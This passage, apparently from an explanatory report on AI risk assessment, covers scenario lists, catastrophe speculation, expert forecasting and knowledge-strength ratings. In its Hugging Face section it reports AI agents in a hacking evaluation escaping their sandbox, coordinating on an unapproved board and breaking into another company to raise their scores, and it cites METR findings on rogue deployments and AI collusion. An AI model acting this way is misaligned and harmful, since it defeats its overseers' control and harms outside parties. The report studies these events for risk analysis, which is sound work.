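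Analysts can avoid this by fixing the list in advance and counting the events that were not on it. Suppose the owners of the hundred reactors did this and recorded three surprises in 30 years. If they again started by treating all frequencies as equally likely, the average would be 0.0013 a year and the upper bound 0.0026, instead of 0.0003 and 0.001. Adding those three events to the list should make future surprises rarer, but nobody knows by how much.

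Even a fair count would be weak evidence about AI, because AI models change too fast for past years to serve as repeated trials. A reactor, by contrast, is much the same machine in its thirtieth year as in its first. The nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete half of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Earlier in the year, *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found a similar pace, up from about threefold annually before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

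If the frequency of unlisted disasters had risen tenfold in each of the three years, three years without one would provide only as much evidence as about five months without one at today's frequency. The upper bound on today's frequency would be about seven disasters a year, and if the growth continued, the upper bound for the coming year would be 27 disasters. Nobody knows whether the frequency rises with the length of tasks, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show that such a short record is very weak evidence against high frequencies.

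### A row with no damage figure

A scenario triplet also needs a consequence, but Kaplan and Garrick's method gives the "other" row only a frequency. Suppose the company releasing the AI model with three dangers adds an "other" row with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. The row adds $200,000 to the expected harm if the damage is $200 million, but $1 billion if the damage is $1 trillion, which is more than three times the total for fraud, grid attacks and pandemics together. The risk curve also depends on the missing damage figure. A $1 trillion surprise would raise the probability of at least $1 trillion in damage from 0.0001 to 0.0011, while a $200 million surprise would not change that probability.

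In practice, analysts may leave out the "other" scenario. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* teaches that analysts often include one, but its worked example doesn't. The example lists four ways a bridge could fail or close to traffic, and assigns the remaining probability, 0.75, to normal operation with no loss. The expected loss is €150,000. Moving one percentage point from normal operation to an unlisted failure costing €20 million would more than double the expected loss.

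### Does every option have the same gap?

The critic of the Reactor Safety Study concluded that nobody should build reactors. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the alternatives to reactors also need risk analyses, which will be incomplete too. They argue that a limitation shared by every option is no reason to prefer one over another.

An incomplete list of scenarios is a weak reason to ban an AI model. No model has a complete list, so a regulator who applied this rule would block all of them, and the ban could also have consequences that nobody had listed.

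But the gaps can differ in size. Suppose a hospital can schedule operations with an AI agent that has been in use for three years or with software that has been in use for 30. If neither has produced a surprise, Kaplan and Garrick's method gives an upper bound of one surprise a year for the agent and 0.1 a year for the software. A critic who prefers the software for this reason is still using their method.

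Options also differ in how much harm a surprise could do and whether anyone could undo it. A company that delays a release by six months can still release the model later. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't recall the copies that other people have made. An incomplete list of scenarios is therefore a better reason to choose reversible steps than to stop altogether.

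### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose shrinking the set of catastrophes that nobody has imagined, rather than estimating its size. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined, which they label with the Latin for "God alone knows". An event can move from unimagined to imagined and from imagined to observed, but never back. They want teams to imagine events before they happen, in a process they call dark speculation, because without this effort many unimagined events would become known only by happening.

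They take their model from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme sends insurers a description of an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The description specifies the street corner, the time and the wind, and the insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed catastrophe scenario. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would add these figures to a running estimate, publish them with the scenario, and then write the next scenario.

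The calculation uses a compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random and each causes a random amount of damage:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total damage up to time t, found by adding up the damage Z from each of the N(t) events so far. If an average of λ events happen a year and each causes an average damage of ξ, the expected damage is λ × ξ a year. The variance, a measure of how much the yearly total varies, is λ × (σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of the damage from a single event. If grid attacks happen at a rate of λ = 0.01 a year and each causes exactly $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year and the standard deviation is $1 billion.

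The main estimate is the sum of frequency times damage (λ × ξ) over all observed and imagined catastrophes. This is still expected harm, calculated from a longer list, but the agency would also publish each catastrophe's frequency and damage.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who doesn't speculate and counts only a share π of the imagined risk. Suppose fraud has already happened, grid attacks and pandemics are only imagined, and π is 0.3. The analyst misses $70 million of expected harm from each imagined danger, and reports $160 million a year instead of $300 million. The analyst also underestimates how much the damage varies. The advantage of speculating is largest in the early rounds, and smaller if this analyst gets better at noticing dangers unaided.

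These results follow almost directly from the assumptions, because leaving out harms always lowers the total. They also measure the analyst's error against the speculators' estimate rather than the true expected harm. If underwriters put the pandemic's frequency at ten times its true value, they would overstate its expected harm by $900 million a year, while an analyst who ignored the pandemic would understate it by only $100 million.

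Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters partly to prevent such overestimates. People who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to find it plausible, while underwriters who had no part in writing it can give it a very low frequency. This is sensible, but the model assumes that the two groups are independent, and nobody has tested whether underwriters judge AI catastrophes well. Insurers can't check their estimates for an imagined catastrophe against thousands of claims, as they can for house fires.

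Detailed stories also make frequencies hard to define. The chance of a bomb at a given corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a given Tuesday is practically zero. To give a useful estimate, underwriters have to treat the story as an example of a wider class of events, and a class that covers every American city will have a much higher frequency than one that covers only Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues ask how much detail underwriters need, but leave the question open.

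The detail is more useful for prevention. In one of their stories, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Each step suggests a defence, such as watching for dangerous requests to AI models, checking laboratories' supplies, and warning passengers. These defences may be worth having even if nobody can say whether the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

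The model leaves out scenarios that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and colleagues justify this by saying that neither analyst can detect them, but they warn that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate the scenarios they still haven't imagined. The same gap affects their rule for when to stop speculating, which is to continue as long as another round is worth more than the resources it takes. The value of another round depends on what the next unimagined catastrophe would be like, which nobody knows.

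They acknowledge other limits too. They treat catastrophes as independent, but a newly discovered method of attack could cause several in a row, and damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets. Scenario writers may favour stories that are dramatic or resemble past events. An AI system with harmful aims might also deliberately do something its overseers had not imagined, much as Brown and Cox's attackers exploit a published ranking of threats. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the scenarios or add to them.

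### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event in July 2026 lets us check some earlier lists. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack vulnerable software. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get information that would raise their scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited.

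The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Defense One (2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part and quotes the investigator Ajeya Cotra calling the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones. OpenAI (2026) called it "unprecedented".

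The general danger was already on several lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was online by May 2026, lists "loss of control" as a risk. This risk includes models that evade their developer's controls or act on their own in ways that would count as theft or extortion if a person did the same. California's SB 53 had used similar wording in 2025.

Other documents came closer to describing parts of the event. A risk table in OpenAI's *Deep research*, online by June 2026, mentions a model compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure through long-range autonomy, but not a model breaking out to attack another company. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories, a level below the tracked categories, because OpenAI thought they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The commentator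 Zvi Mowshowitz objected at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that autonomy was emerging rapidly and belonged at the top level.

The closest match is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published two months before the break-in. METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and examined "rogue deployments", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. It expected them to become much more robust within months. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* adds that METR warned of collusion between AIs.

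None of these documents describes agents in a hacking test working together to attack an outside company for information about the test. Whether the break-in was listed therefore depends on how broad a scenario may be. Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios are categories of events, and a category as broad as "loss of control" covers the break-in. A list of such broad categories can be nearly complete but of little help to someone deciding which systems to watch.

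An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform but runs models under evaluation on a separate system that is not monitored by default. A team that had written a detailed story about a model escaping during a hacking test would probably have asked who was monitoring the tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun adding stronger monitoring and rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023.

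The estimate for "other" also depends on how broad the listed categories are. An analyst who had listed loss of control would count no surprises in three years of frontier AI, which gives an upper bound of one a year. If the analyst had listed only misuse by people, the count would be at least one, and the bound would rise to about 1.6 a year.

Counting surprises also requires companies to report them. An OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents related to the break-in "have been happening for a while", and Anthropic had disclosed one in April, though another OpenAI employee might have called the break-in a surprise. Booth reports that California's SB 53 and a similar New York law require disclosure only when an incident risks a disaster as large as those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the break-in. Alex Bores, the legislator who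 sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure.

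## What expert probabilities of AI catastrophe can support

A company needs probabilities whether it multiplies them by severity or lists scenario triplets. Banks can count cases of fraud, but nobody has records of pandemics engineered with AI, so any probability of such a pandemic has to come from someone's judgement.

### How to ask experts for a probability

Researchers collect such judgements by expert elicitation, a set of structured methods for questioning people. They usually test forecasters for calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them happen. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

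Forecasting contests therefore use scores that also reward people for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A single forecast barely tests a forecaster's skill, so organisers need many questions whose answers become known.

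In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make a first estimate, share evidence and clarify the question in a discussion, and then revise their estimates. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine their final answers mathematically. Murray and colleagues used this protocol in SaferAI's scenario models to reduce overconfidence.

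### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study run from September to November 2025. Of its 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, looking five years ahead. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to things like democracy on a similar scale.

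Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
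| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The average severities are almost identical, but the chance of catastrophe under business as usual ranges from 12.8 to 21.5 per cent. A regulator who saw only the average severities would have little reason to treat false information differently from weapons.

Adding these chances together would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps make a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent. If the catastrophes in the study mostly happened together, the chance of at least one could be little more than the 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities alone. The study didn't include a question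 about how likely they were to happen together.

The catastrophic level also ranges from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so nobody can multiply its probability by a single damage figure. The organisers first set the minimum at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but those were for disasters that kill about 800 million people.

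The experts know about AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to join such a panel. The 95 per cent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, covers the uncertainty in the panel's average but not the chance that the whole panel is wrong. The study is therefore better evidence about which dangers these experts fear most than about how often catastrophes will happen.

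### From test results to attack probabilities

Experts have more evidence to draw on when the question is narrow and close to something measurable. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked whether a criminal gang would succeed in creating and deploying malware, one step of a cyberattack on a large American company. Forecasters in another study had estimated the gang's chance of success without AI at 25 per cent.

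The experts looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking test that rates each puzzle by the fastest human team's solving time. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. As in SaferAI's scenario models, the experts treated each puzzle as the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the gang's chance of success with that model's help. They followed the IDEA protocol and had 15 minutes for each puzzle.

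They put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If the other steps of the attack stayed the same, raising the chance from 25 per cent to between 40 and 65 per cent would multiply the expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6.

Only seven experts gave complete answers, and the organisers excluded two who had misread the question. The remaining five had worked in two groups. On the fourth puzzle, the three in group A began with estimates of 40, 55 and 60 per cent and ended at 55, 60 and 60. The two in group B began at 32 and 35 per cent and both ended at 33. Discussion had brought the estimates within each group closer together but left the two groups about 25 percentage points apart. If the organisers had run only one group, they might have mistaken its agreement for accuracy.

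Group A thought that many gangs lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such puzzles. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than any puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement, and they recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI.

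An uplift study seems to have reduced disagreement among forecasters about biological risk. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasts moved much closer together once the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's estimates. It isn't clear how much of this came from the trial and how much from forecasters moving towards their peers.

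Another advantage of forecasts that depend on a stated ability is that people can update them when tests show that a model has that ability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts was a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that language models had several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

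*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI with certain abilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. It equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and a cost of about $8 million per death. A critic can dispute either number, but the 1.4 million is especially hard to check because the distribution of epidemic deaths has a fat tail.

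### The persuasion tournament

The best-known attempt to put a probability on human extinction from AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and biology, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. For several months they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them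 for persuading others.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

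This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the groups were almost equally accurate, and the institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of long-term risk. Faster progress is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but the chance of extinction also depends on what such systems would do and whether people could control them, which none of the questions tested.

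The median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to pool forecasts. But pooling can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, and most participants made the same error about AI.

Later forecasts of AI progress have been better, though still often too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from 421 people, most of whom already expected rapid progress. Their median forecast was that AI would solve 40 per cent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it solved 40.7 per cent. They expected a score of 62 per cent on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the actual score was 82 per cent. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

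In a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that, before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

### When experts differ tenfold

The tournament's experts gave a median 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, those figures imply 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths. Another danger expected to kill 100 million people by 2100 would therefore rank below AI on the experts' figure and above it on the superforecasters'.

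The same thing can happen to the AI release with three dangers, where fraud and grid attacks each have an expected harm of $100 million a year. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar pandemic at 3 in 10,000 and another puts it at 3 in 100,000. The pandemic's expected harm is $300 million a year by the first estimate, which makes it the largest of the three dangers, and $30 million by the second, which makes it the smallest.

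The ranking still depends on how the analyst pools the two estimates. The simple average is 1.65 in 10,000, which gives $165 million and puts the pandemic first. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For two experts, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their odds. The result is about 0.95 in 10,000, or $95 million, which puts the pandemic last.

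*Dissolving AI Risk* pools such estimates, and in a discussion of the essay its author defends the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepts that there is a reasonable argument for simple averages. For expected harm, the simple average is right if each expert is equally likely to have the true figure. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are making rough guesses at the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Nobody knows which description fits forecasts of AI catastrophe.

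### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of AI catastrophe to make policy, though not to making them as an academic exercise or to giving probabilities to unique events. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If that justification is a probability, the government has to explain where it came from.

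Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no comparable group of past events for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. Forecasters often have to judge which past events are comparable. In 2015, a forecaster estimating the probability that Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations or at countries leaving international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think the groups proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are too different from it to provide a useful probability.

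A good theory could also supply a probability. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. There is no similar theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

Without past cases or a theory, the public would have to trust a forecaster's judgement because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't show that someone is right about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score.

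That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and 99 per cent of those questions are about events with a true probability above 1 per cent. An organiser could test for exaggeration with far fewer questions by asking only about rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance and none of them happens, the forecaster has probably exaggerated, because an accurate forecaster would see this only about 5 per cent of the time. But the 300 events would have to be events like bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to AI. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a bigger problem than the scoring.

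They also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also think an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of their range, because the logarithmic score, another common score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens.

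The worry about who takes part is reasonable, but the worry about scoring is weaker. The analysts of the AI release thought the pandemic's yearly frequency was probably 1 in 100,000 but might be 91 in 100,000. They would do best on the logarithmic score by reporting their probability-weighted average, 10 in 100,000. That is ten times the most likely value, but it is also the correct figure for calculating expected harm.

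### Multiplying the ways humanity might survive

Some philosophers try to make the probability easier to explain by dividing it into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. Extremely powerful AI may prove too hard to build, or humanity may ban it. If it does arrive, its goals may be compatible with human survival (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four fail:

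P(doom) = P(no technical barrier) × P(no ban | no barrier) × P(no alignment | neither) × P(no oversight | none of the others)

"Doom" here includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy, so the results aren't comparable with the tournament's. If each of the four layers has a 50 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, P(doom) is 6.25 per cent. An optimist who gives each layer a 90 per cent chance gets 0.01 per cent, and a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent gets 66 per cent. The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ by a factor of only nine.

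Cappelen and colleagues still conclude that the chance of doom is at least 5 per cent. Suppose there is at most an 80 per cent chance that a technical barrier or a ban stops extremely powerful AI. An optimist who puts P(doom) below 5 per cent must then think that alignment or oversight would have at least a 75 per cent chance of working. This argument is useful because it makes clear what optimists have to defend, but it doesn't show that 75 per cent is too high.

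Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but argues that total ignorance about the layers doesn't lead to 6.25 per cent. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment. If alignment has failed, oversight then has a 25 per cent chance of working instead of 50. Grossi gets a higher figure still by adding methods that depend on a successful ban, and much lower ones by adding ways to survive that nobody has thought of:

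| Assumption | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each with a 50 per cent chance | 6.25% |
| Half of oversight methods need alignment | 9.4% |
| A third need alignment and a third need a ban | 10.4% |
| The original four layers and one unknown way to survive | 3.1% |
| The original four layers and four unknown ways to survive | 0.39% |

Every row of the table starts from the same lack of evidence, yet the highest answer is about 27 times the lowest. This is a strong objection to deriving a probability from ignorance, even though someone could reply that the original 50 per cent for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed, so a careful person would have allowed for the connection.

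In a reply to other critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that any ways to survive that they missed would make their figure an upper bound, but they doubt that they missed much. They compare their estimate to judging whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. But people know those reasons from experience of many parties, and nobody has seen a civilization survive the arrival of powerful AI. The figure is also an upper bound only if the chances given to the four layers aren't too generous, and Grossi disputes this for oversight.

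Grossi adds that trying to strengthen one layer may weaken another. If a ban on AI research slowed safety work but eventually failed, people might have to control a powerful system with outdated methods. Giving each layer a fixed probability would leave out this effect, much as a fixed probability of attack leaves out how attackers respond to a defence.

### The probability behind a decision

Bayesians reply to the sceptics that officials can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and would halve the chance of the trillion-dollar pandemic. It is worth buying if the yearly probability p satisfies:

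0.5 × p × $1 trillion > $40 million

This is true when p is above 8 in 100,000. An official who rejects the safeguard because the probability is unknown makes the same choice as one who is confident it is below 8 in 100,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor face a version of this problem. They advise governments not to restrict AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about probabilities. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asks whether, given the uncertainty, policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Their answer, in a footnote, is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. Much of the dispute is therefore about who has to prove their case.

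Even under the Bayesian argument, the official's choice shows only which side of a threshold p is on, and only if the official is weighing expected harm against cost. If someone rejects a safeguard because it invades users' privacy, their choice doesn't show how likely they think a pandemic is. The argument also doesn't make any expert's estimate more accurate.

But officials often need to know only which side of the threshold the probability is on. The two experts who put the pandemic at 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 100,000 would value this safeguard at $150 million and $15 million a year, respectively. Both would buy it for $1 million and refuse it at $1 billion, so their disagreement matters only if the price is between $15 million and $150 million, as it is here. More discussion might not bring their estimates closer, since few people in the tournament changed their minds after months of argument.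 A laboratory trial of how much AI helps people who try to make a virus would give them new evidence.

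## Risk as uncertainty judged by the strength of knowledge

New evidence can make a probability more trustworthy without changing it. Suppose an expert puts the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic at 1 in 10,000, studies the results of a laboratory trial, and then gives the same figure. The estimate now has much better support, but the expected harm is still $100 million a year and the scenario triplet is unchanged. The Norwegian risk scientist Terje Aven thinks a description of risk should show this difference in support.

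### Aven's definition

Aven defines risk as (A, C, U), where A stands for events, C for their consequences and U for uncertainty about both. On an offshore oil platform, A might be a gas leak and C the number of people it kills. Nobody knows in advance whether the leak will happen or how many people will die, and this lack of knowledge is U.

Aven argues in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* that probability is only a tool for describing risk, not part of its definition, because people face risk when they drive a car even if nobody has calculated a probability. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to define risk. The number of road deaths in a country varies little from year to year, so anyone who equated risk with uncertainty would have to call the risk small, even if thousands of people died every year.

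Some social scientists had defined risk as an uncertain event or consequence. In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, Aven and Renn (2009) object that this clashes with ordinary speech, because people call risks high or low but cannot say that of an event. They instead define risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity, with respect to something that humans value. Aven treats this as a rewording of (A, C, U). The reference to what humans value covers harms with no market price, such as a loss of privacy.

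In *Risk assessment and risk management*, Aven (2016) has the assessor describe a risk as (C′, Q, K). C′ is the set of events and consequences the assessor chooses to study, and Q is a measure of the uncertainty about them. K is the background knowledge that supports both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. For the AI release with three dangers, C′ might be a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, and Q might be a probability of 0.0001 a year. K would include the tests of the model, the opinions of virologists, and assumptions, such as the assumption that nobody steals the model's weights.

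Probability is the most common choice for Q, but an assessor could also use an interval or a verbal judgement. Aven treats Kaplan and Garrick's triplets and the combination of probability and severity as possible descriptions of risk, not as risk itself. Expected loss can be informative for large populations, such as the insurer's 10,000 independent customers. But Aven would like to see it "wiped out" as a general definition of risk because it misguides decision-makers in many cases.

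This is partly a disagreement about the word "risk". Someone who prefers Kaplan and Garrick's definition could still attach K to every triplet. The more practical questions are whether a probability needs a rating of the knowledge behind it and whether assessors can produce useful ratings.

### Four conditions for strong knowledge

The usual rating scheme comes from Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, published in 2009. It has four criteria:

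| Criterion | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People understand the phenomena well, and the models predict accurately enough | People don't understand the phenomena well, or the models are missing or predict poorly |
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broad agreement | Lack of agreement |

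Knowledge is strong only if all four conditions for strong knowledge hold, and weak if any condition for weak knowledge holds. Otherwise, it is moderate. Flage and Aven originally rated uncertainty as minor, moderate or significant. *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) explains that later papers kept the conditions but used them to rate knowledge instead, so significant uncertainty became weak knowledge.

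Suppose the assessors of the AI release reach these judgements:

| Criterion | Fraud | Grid attack | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Good | Good, but with crude models | Poor, because nobody knows how much AI helps |
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Fairly reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Years of reported losses | A few past attacks | None |
| Experts | Broad agreement | Some disagreement | Estimates that differ tenfold |
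| Overall | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

All three dangers have an expected harm of $100 million a year, but the assessors now have a reason to trust the figure for fraud more than the one for the pandemic. Even the rating for fraud depends on the assumption that criminals will keep using AI much as they do now.

To judge whether a gap in knowledge is important, Flage and Aven also ask how far the uncertain input would have to change to alter the conclusion. The release brings benefits worth $400 million a year against an expected harm of $300 million, so it would fail the cost-benefit test if the expected harm of any one danger more than doubled. Years of data make it very unlikely that the assessors have underestimated fraud by that much. But experts' estimates of the probability of a pandemic differ by a factor of ten, so the assessors could easily have underestimated it by a factor of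 two. The pandemic figure is therefore the one to investigate. If the benefits were worth $40 billion a year, the same weak knowledge would matter much less, because the result would change only if a pandemic were about 400 times as likely as estimated.

Flage and Aven also suggest that a measure that reduces uncertainty could count as reducing risk, even if the calculated risk hardly changes. This is harder to accept, because a study that confirms the pandemic estimate saves no lives unless it leads to a better decision.

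### A résumé-screening example

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recently applied the scheme to AI fairness research in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, where they reviewed studies of AI hiring tools. Of the 21 fairness measures they examined, 20 measure the size of an unfairness and only one measures a likelihood. Three-quarters of the reported results were single figures with no indication of how much they might vary, and an initial review found no study that formally described its epistemic uncertainty.

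They then reanalysed an experiment in which a language model called GritLM ranked résumés for real job advertisements. The candidates were imaginary and equally qualified, and their names suggested that they were white or Black men. For the top 50 candidates in each test, Wilson and colleagues divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. By a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 indicates discrimination.

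The average ratio was 0.763, and it fell below 0.8 in 55.4 per cent of tests, with a narrow 95 per cent confidence interval of 54.1 to 56.7 per cent. But Wilson and colleagues rated their knowledge as weak, because the experiment made strong simplifications, such as leaving out any human reviewer. The narrow interval shows that a similar experiment would probably give a similar result, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a company uses the model to hire people.

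Wilson and colleagues also tried a cut-off of two-thirds, based on statistical significance, and the share of discriminatory tests fell to 20.7 per cent. Combining the two results, they suggest that the chance of harm is between 19.67 and 56.70 per cent. This interval is useful as a warning that the result depends on the cut-off, but it mixes factual uncertainty with a choice of definition. Someone has to decide which ratio counts as discrimination, and more tests of GritLM wouldn't reveal the answer.

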